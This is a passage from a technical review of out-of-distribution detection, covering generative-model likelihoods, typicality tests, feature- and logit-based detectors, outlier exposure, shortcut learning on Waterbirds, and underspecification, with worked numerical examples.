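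Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried it with a model called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. Likelihoods appear here in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

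| Images given to Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| An image of one solid colour | 0.589 |

The gap between the two collections is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. Glow also assigned handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing after training on clothing, and two other kinds of generative model behaved similarly. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. The effect is asymmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

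Nalisnick and colleagues explain that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's house-number images vary less around them. A bell curve is densest at its centre, so data that stay closer to the centre get higher densities. The researchers' approximate formula predicts SVHN's higher likelihood for a simplified version of Glow, whatever the model's trained parameters are. It also correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their likelihood.

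Unlike with the rotated Gaussian, where the distribution of scores stayed the same and no rule based on them could work, the scores here do change. They move in the unexpected direction, so a detector that flags low densities does worse than chance. A rule that also flagged unusually *high* densities might succeed.

### The densest point is not a typical one

High-dimensional Gaussians suggest why high densities could be suspicious. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the log-density is a constant minus r²/2. The average of r² is d, and with 3,072 dimensions a typical sample has r² within about 78 of 3,072. The all-zero input has r² = 0, so its log-density is higher by about

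3,072 / 2 = 1,536 nats,

where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. Its density is about 10^667 times that of a typical sample. Nevertheless, samples near zero essentially never occur, because the region around the centre has so little volume. The probability of a sample even half as far from the centre as usual is below 1 in 10^424.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It averages −log p over one or more inputs and raises an alarm if the result is too far above or below the average on the training data. For the Gaussian, it easily flags the all-zero input. It also detected SVHN and other difficult datasets in several cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

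Zhang and colleagues point out that a typicality test is still a test of the log-density. If a shift preserves the distribution of log p, it also preserves the distribution of log p's distance from its average, so the rotated points pass this test too. In 3,072 dimensions, the input (1, 1, …, 1) has r² of exactly 3,072 and gets a perfect typicality score, but as an image it would be one solid colour. Nalisnick and colleagues guarantee that the test succeeds with enough data, but their guarantee excludes new data whose typical inputs all lie among the model's typical inputs.

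### Was the density wrong?

The SVHN result has two competing explanations. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, note that a model's typical inputs may not be in its densest region, as in the Gaussian. On this account, a house number could have high density even under the true distribution of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the trained models are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, however many samples they took, so its true density there should be zero.

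They show that a very small error can make an excellent generator a poor detector. Suppose a million training images are equally probable, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly above the 0.99 in a million left for each training image. The model's average log-likelihood on real data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256, and 99% of the images it generates are still correct. If there are only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each of them more probable than a training image.

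Zhang and colleagues also object that typicality is an arbitrary criterion. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical sequences have about 75 heads, so the all-heads sequence is not typical. But it is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times as probable as any one sequence with exactly 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence would give a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so neither small size nor high probability justifies preferring the typical set.

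Other evidence also suggests that the fault lies in the models. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that normalizing flows such as Glow learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a different generative model to give low densities to chosen OOD images, and its likelihoods on the training distribution stayed high. Better models therefore exist within the same families, but finding them this way requires examples of what to reject. Zhang and colleagues' main assumption, that the true distributions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, is plausible but, as they acknowledge, untestable.

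### A perfect density can still give the wrong ranking

Correcting every error in the model would not settle the matter when distributions overlap, because a density depends on the units in which someone records the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, derive this from the rule for changing variables. If an invertible function f turns x into z, then

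p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

in one dimension. Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it pushes them together, the density rises.

Take a factory that measures steel balls by their diameter x, as a fraction of the largest possible diameter, and suppose the density of x is 2x. A detector flags the 5% of balls with the lowest density. The same factory could equally record surface area, which is proportional to x², or volume, which is proportional to x³:

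| Measurement | Density of a ball with x = 0.1 | Density of a ball with x = 0.9 | Balls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 0.20 | 1.80 | x below 0.22 |
| Surface area | 1.00 | 1.00 | No basis for choosing |
| Volume | 6.67 | 0.74 | x above 0.97 |

All three measurements contain the same information about each ball, and all three densities are exactly right, yet the detector flags small balls in one case and large balls in another. Typicality tests also depend on the choice of measurement. When the balls are measured by surface area, every ball has the average log-density and passes.

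Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of variables can, under mild conditions, make the density uniform in any number of dimensions, and that another can give every point an arbitrary density. They argue that whether a point is an anomaly should not depend on the choice of variables, and conclude that a detector needs explicit prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of variables cannot move a point from outside the distribution's support to inside it. If OOD inputs always lie outside the support, their density is zero after any change of variables, and a perfect density model would detect them all.

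When the supports overlap, a perfect model can detect outliers less well than a flawed one. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second model on 40,000 of its samples. The true density separated those samples from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96. The second model fit the samples less well but reached 0.98, because its errors happened to lower the densities of the celebrity photographs more than those of the samples.

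### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio t(x)/p(x) compares the density t of the shifted data with the density p of P. A change of units divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. When the ratio is the score, p_S/t_S equals p/t, and the formula for Q\* gives t × p/t = p. Q\* is then P itself, so the formula yields no shift that the score misses.

But the designer must know t. In the Gaussian example with the mean at (3, 4), the likelihood ratio depends only on 3x₁ + 4x₂, which captures the whole divergence of 12.5. If the mean moves to (4, −3) instead, the total divergence is the same, but 3x₁ + 4x₂ still has mean zero and its distribution does not change, so the score that is optimal for the first shift has no power to detect the second.

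Researchers have tried stand-ins for t. Zhang and colleagues list a generative model trained on distorted images, a general-purpose image compressor and a model trained on a broad collection of photographs. They note that each is a guess about the alternative, and that the best guess depends on the OOD data. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several likelihood ratios aimed at the most important shifts, but has not tested this.

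### Several scores at once

Adding a second score can help detect a shift that the first one misses. Hallberg Szabadváry combined the forecaster's score with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of the training data relative to their spread. The combined score detected the shift to (20, 10), a mean 20 standard deviations from that centre by this measure.

Jaziri and colleagues designed a detector, DISC, to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it. DISC adds noise to an image, has a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) restore it, and records several measures of similarity between the original and restored images at different noise levels. Different shifts leave different patterns in these measures. In their tests, ordinary scores often separated OOD data from ID data well but could not identify the kind of OOD data. They report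 that DISC could identify it, and that DISC matched or surpassed existing detectors at separating OOD data from ID data.

A list of scores is still a summary of the data, so a detector that sees only the list can't detect shifts that preserve its joint distribution. A hundred scores of 32 bits each hold at most 3,200 bits, compared with 24,576 in a small colour image. Testing the scores separately also means dividing the allowed false alarm rate among the tests. With the Bonferroni correction, 20 tests with a combined limit of 5% get 0.25% each. If one of those scores follows a bell curve and a shift moves it by two standard deviations, the chance of detecting the shift from that score falls from 64% at the 5% limit to 21% at 0.25%.

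Another option is to keep updating the score as new data arrive, as some conformal methods already do, so that the changes it misses vary over time. Hallberg Szabadváry thinks this may make such tests harder to evade, but calls the idea speculative.

### Tests that respond to every change

Goodness-of-fit tests compare a whole sample with a known distribution, and many of them detect any fixed change once the sample is large enough. But Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that at any given sample size, such tests have real power against only a few kinds of change. Using one therefore doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a score.

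His result treats each independent way in which a distribution can change as a direction, and measures the size of a shift so that it grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For each direction, let the gain be the largest difference between a test's power and its false alarm rate α, for shifts up to size K. Then

sum of (gain)² over all directions ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on the test or the number of directions, so a designer can choose how to distribute the gains but cannot make them large in every direction.

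Suppose inputs have 3,072 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and the mean of one coordinate moves up or down by 0.1. With 400 inputs, K is 0.1 × √400 = 2, and at a 5% false alarm rate the right-hand side is 2.55. A designer who knows which coordinate will move can detect the shift 52% of the time. If any coordinate could move, every test has at least one coordinate whose shift it detects at most 7.9% of the time. A natural test that treats all coordinates alike, by summing their squared sample means, detects the shift less than 6% of the time, whichever coordinate moves.

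The sum-of-squares test detects the same shift more reliably with more data, about 36% of the time with 10,000 inputs and almost always with 40,000. But no amount of data lets a detector find a shift that leaves the distribution of its score unchanged.

Familiar tests are also more sensitive to some changes than to others, and their users may not know this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of data below each value with the share expected there. It has at least some power against every change, but Janssen reports that it is most sensitive to shifts in the median.

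Some tests adapt to the data instead. In *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, Inglot and Ledwina (1996) studied one that chooses how many directions to examine, and concluded that, unlike classical tests, it responds well to a very broad range of changes. Janssen replies that this conclusion relies on a false alarm rate that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. At a fixed rate such as 5%, and for shifts near the limit of detectability, such a test can end up concentrating on its first direction and detecting changes in the others no better than chance. In his follow-up, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, he finds that even the best achievable average power becomes flat as the number of directions grows. He advises statisticians to find out which changes their tests detect best, and to choose a test based on the changes that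 matter in the experiment.

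## Classifiers whose features cannot show that an object is new

Some detectors lose the evidence of a change before they compute a score, because they work from a classifier's internal summary of an image. Training shapes that summary to separate the known classes from each other, and that task may not require information that would reveal a new class. Li and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach, and that better scores and larger networks do not remove it.

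### Features and logits

A neural network processes an image in layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called features, 768 of them in ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. The last layer computes one weighted sum of these features, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks produces logits of 1, 5 and 2, the probability of "cat" is e⁵ / (e¹ + e⁵ + e²), or about 94%.

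Logit-based detectors use the output of this last step. The standard one flags an image when its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest of its class probabilities, is low.

Feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features, φ(x), are from those of the training images. The best-known score uses the mean features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. This Mahalanobis score is

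s(x) = −min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to the usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent one has a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 3 in the first adds 9 to the squared distance, but a difference of 3 in the second adds only 0.09.

The last layer computes the logits from the features, so two images with identical features get identical scores from every existing or future detector that uses only features or logits.

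### Dogs with the features of cats

A network can learn to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it correctly labelled 95% of new images from these classes. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' in a two-dimensional plot. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

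A single score can fail even when the features contain the necessary information, so Li and colleagues also trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from features with ID or OOD labels. A real detector does not have these labels. They gave the oracle features from four networks trained on ImageNet and tested it on held-out images. The OOD images came from Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), and the collection of unseen classes that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) introduced in *ImageNet-OOD*. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD.

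Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. That is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier, and one with a curved boundary might do better with the same features. Still, the oracle was trained on labelled examples of exactly the classes it needed to reject, which is a large advantage over any ordinary detector.

### Useful directions among hundreds

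A novelty score can perform poorly even when the features contain evidence that an object is new. Suppose the 768 features of a single known class vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class differs only by a shift of 3 in one feature. The squared distance from the known class's mean along that feature alone separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 31 irrelevant features lowers the AUROC to about 0.76, and using all 768 lowers it to about 0.56. The shift adds 9 to the average squared distance, but random variation in the other 767 features gives that distance a standard deviation of about 39.

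Li and colleagues measured this effect in real networks. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the best directions depended on the OOD data. For the transformer ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that collection but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

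Designers can remove some irrelevant variation without OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied PCA to ID features alone and discarded the directions with the least variation, which broadly improved detection scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a version that used only the directions of the predicted class worked better. The simpler method in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every feature vector to the same length, because the ordinary Mahalanobis score often fails to flag OOD images whose feature vectors are short. The paper reports consistent improvements across networks, training methods and OOD collections. But neither method identifies the best directions for detecting a particular new class.

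*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap in 19 settings between a linear classifier with OOD labels and detectors without them. Both used measurements of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. The linear classifier reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The title overstates some of the results. When Balachandran held out one class of scanned document at a time, detectors without labels still reached 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the linear classifier. The gap was much wider for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the detectors reached 0.51 to 0.60 and the linear classifier reached 0.88.

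The same work shows that the detector is not the cause of every bad result. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, far below chance, because both the network and the detector had been trained on memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### Unsure about the label, or new

Li and colleagues think feature-based detectors measure distance and logit-based detectors measure uncertainty about the label, neither of which is the same as novelty. For example, a cat in a very unusual pose can have features far from those of other cats, while a dog's features can lie among them.

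An ID image can have two reasonable labels. A photograph of a desk might show both a keyboard and a mouse, which are separate ImageNet classes. If the classifier gives each a probability of 50%, the MSP is low even though the photograph is an ordinary ID image. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with several correct labels. Logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

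The opposite error occurs when a new object has the features that distinguish one known class from another. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. Logit-based scores from networks trained on ImageNet did about as well as chance at detecting that images from the "striped" class in the Textures dataset were new.

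MSP performs poorly partly because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −4, so MSP discards the logits' overall level. Scores that keep this level, such as the largest logit, also perform poorly. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the other logit-based scores also missed more than 60%.

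Li and colleagues also found high miss rates in language. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs based on image captions. At a 5% false alarm rate, its logit-based scores missed 95% to 96% of the pairs, no better than raising alarms at random. But these pairs pose the same task as the training data, so BART may have answered many correctly. The result is therefore clear evidence that the scores did not detect the new source, but much weaker evidence that they failed to detect errors.

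### Combining scores and training on outliers

Combining feature-based and logit-based detectors would help if they failed on different images. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized MSP. The sum improved detection on Textures for several networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established hybrid that combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main ID directions, also did not consistently beat the simpler scores. If a dog has the same features as a cat, both parts of any such combination give it the same score as the cat.

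Outlier exposure, the use of images from other collections in training, changes the classifier itself. The training loss rewards it for giving every known class an equal probability on those images:

loss = classification loss on ID images + α × loss against equal probabilities on outliers.

Here α weights the second term. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5 and compared ResNet-18 with and without outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of the known classes that came from other sources or had artificial distortions such as blur. The classifier had learned to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, including ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

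The benefit on benchmarks can still be substantial. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces a score based on the gap between the largest logit and the others. The score reduces the miss rate by 2.26% compared with MSP, and adding it to MixOE, a version of outlier exposure, reduces MixOE's miss rate by 8.29%.

A designer could instead add an "anything else" class and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. The new class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

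### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Other methods are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right model due to limited data. Ensemble methods train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over a network's parameters instead of a single setting. Researchers hope that plausible models will agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere.

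Li and colleagues object that collecting more ID data reduces this uncertainty without making an OOD input any less new. They tested a Bayesian last layer that used ResNet-18's features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data increased, the layer's plausible settings converged and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary model.

This argument is strongest for a model like theirs, which has few enough parameters that the data can determine them. Even with unlimited ID data, large networks can agree on every ID image but disagree on other images, so an ensemble of them might still detect some new objects. But its members won't necessarily disagree about a dog. If they all learned to separate cats from vehicles by the same cues, they may all confidently label the dog a cat.

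### What scale and pretraining add

Pretraining on a large, varied dataset is a more promising remedy, because a network trained to recognize many kinds of object may have features that distinguish dogs from cats even if its current task doesn't need them. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points to strong near-OOD results from pretrained vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A few examples of outlier classes can improve these results markedly. The paper also warns that retraining the whole network for a specific task can distort the pretrained features.

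Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally helps. At a 5% false alarm rate, MSP missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet images without labels. On Textures, the miss rate fell from 66% to 48%. But even with the largest network's features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

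Some of the improvement comes from test classes being less new to the networks. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and saw a sharp rise in AUROC among accurate ones pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. These networks had already learned from images of the supposedly unseen classes. *OODBench* (2026) argues that researchers can no longer assume a test class is absent from the training data of modern vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. An object may be outside the current list of labels but familiar from pretraining. This familiarity helps detection, but tests on such objects provide little evidence about detecting objects that are also absent from pretraining.

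Mistakes in ImageNet itself provide a harder test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They found 655 that clearly show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same source as the ID images, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style.

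Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector for ResNet-50 missed 80.2% of the 655 images. The lowest miss rate for any of the eight was 64.4%, with DINOv3-7B, a much larger network whose pretrained features the researchers left unchanged. The study also included vision-language models, but no combination of model and detector missed fewer than 51%. The images are unusually difficult because people had mistaken them for members of known classes, and over half show close relatives of the class on the label. These miss rates therefore don't estimate how often a detector would fail on ordinary new objects, but they are evidence that scale has not solved the problem for new objects that closely resemble known classes.

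Vision-language models can also use the names of classes the designer wants to reject. One such method, NegLabel, compares an image with the known class names and a list of other names, then computes the known names' share of the total similarity. It multiplies the similarities by 100 and exponentiates them, so small differences matter. If the fish has a similarity of 0.28 to "electric ray" and 0.30 to "barb", "barb" contributes e² (about 7.4) times as much, and the known share is only 12% if the remaining names contribute almost nothing. If "barb" isn't on the list, the known share stays near 100%. NegLabel chooses its list from the words least similar to the known classes, so close relatives of those classes are likely to be missing. A related method uses a language model to suggest plausible outliers instead, so its success depends partly on those suggestions.

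*ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on an almond-sorting task with industrial images and found that they generally performed worse than specialized detectors. The paper concludes that CLIP and similar models cannot be a universal solution, because they fail on specialized data that their pretraining did not cover.

### Predicting errors instead

Yang and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a detector should find new classes, as earlier work aimed to do, or inputs on which the classifier fails, as some researchers now prefer. Under the second goal, part of Li and colleagues' complaint no longer applies, because it is reasonable to flag an ambiguous ID photograph if the classifier may be wrong about it. But a dog that the classifier confidently labels a cat is both new and misclassified, so a detector that scores it like a cat fails at both goals.

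Detectors designed to spot novel inputs can be poor at predicting errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that feature-based OOD detectors consistently do worse than MSP at ranking a classifier's correct predictions above its mistakes. They explain that much of what these detectors measure, such as how clearly an image belongs to one class, already affects MSP.

Around any given image, small movements change MSP appreciably in only one direction in feature space. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so a small change in any of the other 767 directions has almost no effect on MSP. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation, compares what is left with training images of the predicted class, and combines the result with MSP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead keep the main directions and discard the rest, so which directions are useful may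 depend on the purpose.

CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, by Shin and Kim's main measure of how well a score ranks errors. Some gains were very small. For two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain where MSP had been weaker. Improvements were largest on natural changes such as unusual photographs and artistic renderings. Every object in these tests had a correct label among the known ones, so the tests don't measure how CANARY would handle an object for which no label is right.

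A deployed system usually has to detect both OOD inputs and its own errors on ID inputs, and getting better at one can make it worse at the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which trains on images made by pasting together pieces of other images. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD but worse at ranking its own errors on ID images.

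They recommend scoring novelty and error separately and accepting a prediction only if it passes both thresholds. The best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold on the same data, since a designer can set one so low that it rejects nothing. In their tests, adding a novelty score to MSP helped considerably when the OOD images were very different from the known classes, but only marginally when the new classes resembled the known ones.

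## Familiar inputs on which a learned shortcut stops working

A classifier can recognize familiar objects by a shortcut and then fail on them when the shortcut stops working. If it identifies ducks by the water around them, for example, it may mislabel a duck in a forest. The duck and the forest are both familiar, and only the combination is unusual.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. A classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

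With standard training, a ResNet-50 network labelled 97.3% of new images correctly, when each of the four combinations of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training images. Its accuracy on the worst combination was only 60.0%. Such failures barely lower the average because few images break the usual pairing of bird and background. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a classifier that mislabelled all of them would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

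The network had labelled nearly every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so it had probably memorized some of the exceptions without learning to ignore backgrounds. Stopping training early limits memorization, but it made the shortcut's failures worse. Accuracy on the worst combination fell to 6.7%, while average accuracy was still 93.8%.

Sagawa and colleagues raised that 6.7% to 86.0% with a method that minimizes the loss on whichever combination is currently worst. The method needs a background label for every training image, so the designer must already suspect the shortcut. It also prepares the classifier only for changes in how often the known combinations occur. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest combination, and most methods lost accuracy on it.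 One method that had been slightly ahead on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The paper's own method, which also allows for changes within a combination, lost less accuracy.

### A cue that reverses

A simple model shows what a detector could do about a broken shortcut. Each input has a true feature, which always gives the correct answer, and a cue, which usually matches it. Both are either 0 or 1. They agree in 95% of training cases but only 5% of deployment cases:

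| Cue | True feature | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 47.5% |

The accuracy of a classifier that copies the cue falls from 95% to 5%, but the cue and the true feature each still equal 1 on half of the inputs. A detector that uses only the cue therefore does no better than chance at detecting the shift, no matter how many inputs it collects. The classifier's confidence does not reveal the shift either, because it depends only on the cue and stays at 95%.

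A detector with access to both can flag every disagreement, which gives it a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 95%. The total variation distance between the two columns of the table is 0.90, so no detector can achieve higher power on a single input at that false alarm rate.

If the cue and feature had agreed in only 80% of training cases, the same rule would have a false alarm rate of 20%. To get back to 5%, the detector would have to ignore three out of four disagreements, and its power would drop to about 24%. It could avoid this loss of power by waiting for five independent inputs and raising an alarm only if the cue and feature disagree on at least four of them. The false alarm rate would then be 0.7% and the power 98%.

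A detector given only the cue therefore cannot detect the shift. For that detector it is a pure concept shift, because the cue has the same distribution as before but now predicts the opposite answer. A detector given both features can easily detect the shift, because the frequencies of their paired values have changed. Each pair still has the same correct answer, so this is a covariate shift for the second detector.

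A shift can be undetectable in two senses. If everything the system observes keeps the same distribution, the shift cannot be detected without new information, such as true labels. A shift can also be detectable in the raw inputs but not by a detector that shares the classifier's representation, as with the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats.

Detection is harder on real images than in the model because the detector isn't given the cue and feature to compare. It would have to monitor many possible pairs, and ordinary images often break at least one usual pattern. If 100 such patterns each failed independently in 5% of training images, a detector that flagged any broken pattern would flag 99.4% of in-distribution images.

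In another respect, the shift in the Waterbirds test set is easier to detect than the shift in the model. The test set divides each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds, so half of its images show water, compared with about a quarter of the training images. A batch detector could pick up this change from the backgrounds alone.

### Landscapes without birds

Shortcuts can also make ordinary OOD detection worse. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched in 50%, 70% or 90% of cases. A 50% match means that the background carries no information about the bird. The OOD images included landscapes with no bird in them, as well as three unrelated collections. With a logit-based score and a 5% false alarm rate, the detectors missed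 these shares of the OOD images:

| OOD images | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 23% | 43% | 53% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15% | 26% | 44% |

The results varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for the empty landscapes. Detectors missed 60% of those landscapes even when there was no shortcut to learn, so the shortcut explains only part of the difficulty. The shortcut does seem to explain the classifier's labels, since the classifier labeled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds on average.

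Feature-based scores caught nearly all of the easy cases, the images from the three unrelated collections. At a 70% match, the Mahalanobis score missed 0.8% of these images, compared with 48% for the maximum softmax probability. But the Mahalanobis score still missed 69% of the empty landscapes, and even the best of the five scores missed 58% of them.

Ming and colleagues also prove that an input can contain nothing relevant to the known classes and still get any level of confidence short of certainty. In their model, the classifier adds up evidence from the true features and from the cue. If an input offers no evidence from the true features and the two classes are equally common, then

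P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βa)),

where a is the strength of the cue and β is a positive constant that reflects how informative the cue was in training. With β = 1 and a cue whose standard deviation is 1, the average cue strength for class 1 is also 1. A strength of 1.47 is enough for 95% confidence, and that is less than half a standard deviation above the average. An ordinary lake could therefore produce a confident "waterbird".

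Some training methods look for relationships that hold across several environments, on the theory that a shortcut will work in some and fail in others. A proof shows that if there are no more environments than dimensions of background variation, and the average backgrounds are linearly independent, some combination of background features predicts the answer equally well in every environment. These methods can then mistake that combination for a true feature.

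These experiments used landscapes to which neither label applies. They are evidence that shortcuts interfere with detecting unfamiliar content, but they don't measure how often a detector would flag an image of a gull in a forest, because that image has a correct label.

### Models that fit the training data equally well

If the cue and the true feature agreed in every training case, a classifier could use either one and be 100% accurate on those cases. More training data of the same kind would give no reason to prefer the true feature. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar performance on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently after a shift.

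They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the shortcut. In one of their examples, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so they could contain information that was missing from the picture of the lesion.

The cue-and-feature model can also produce a structural failure. Suppose blur lets a classifier read the true feature correctly only 90% of the time, while the cue is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the cue is right in 68% of cases, so the most accurate classifier for the training distribution follows the cue. All well-trained classifiers would then tend to fail in the same way, whereas underspecified ones can fail differently from one another.

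Epidemic forecasting is a simple example of underspecification. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This growth rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.2 per day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.6 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of D.

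The same thing happened with real genetic data, in 1,000 models that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants and differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable variants they used. The models performed similarly on British patients, but their performance varied much more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so testing on British patients was almost no help in picking a model for the others.

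Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training all scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. Despite these similar scores, there was still substantial uncertainty about how each would perform under a distribution shift.

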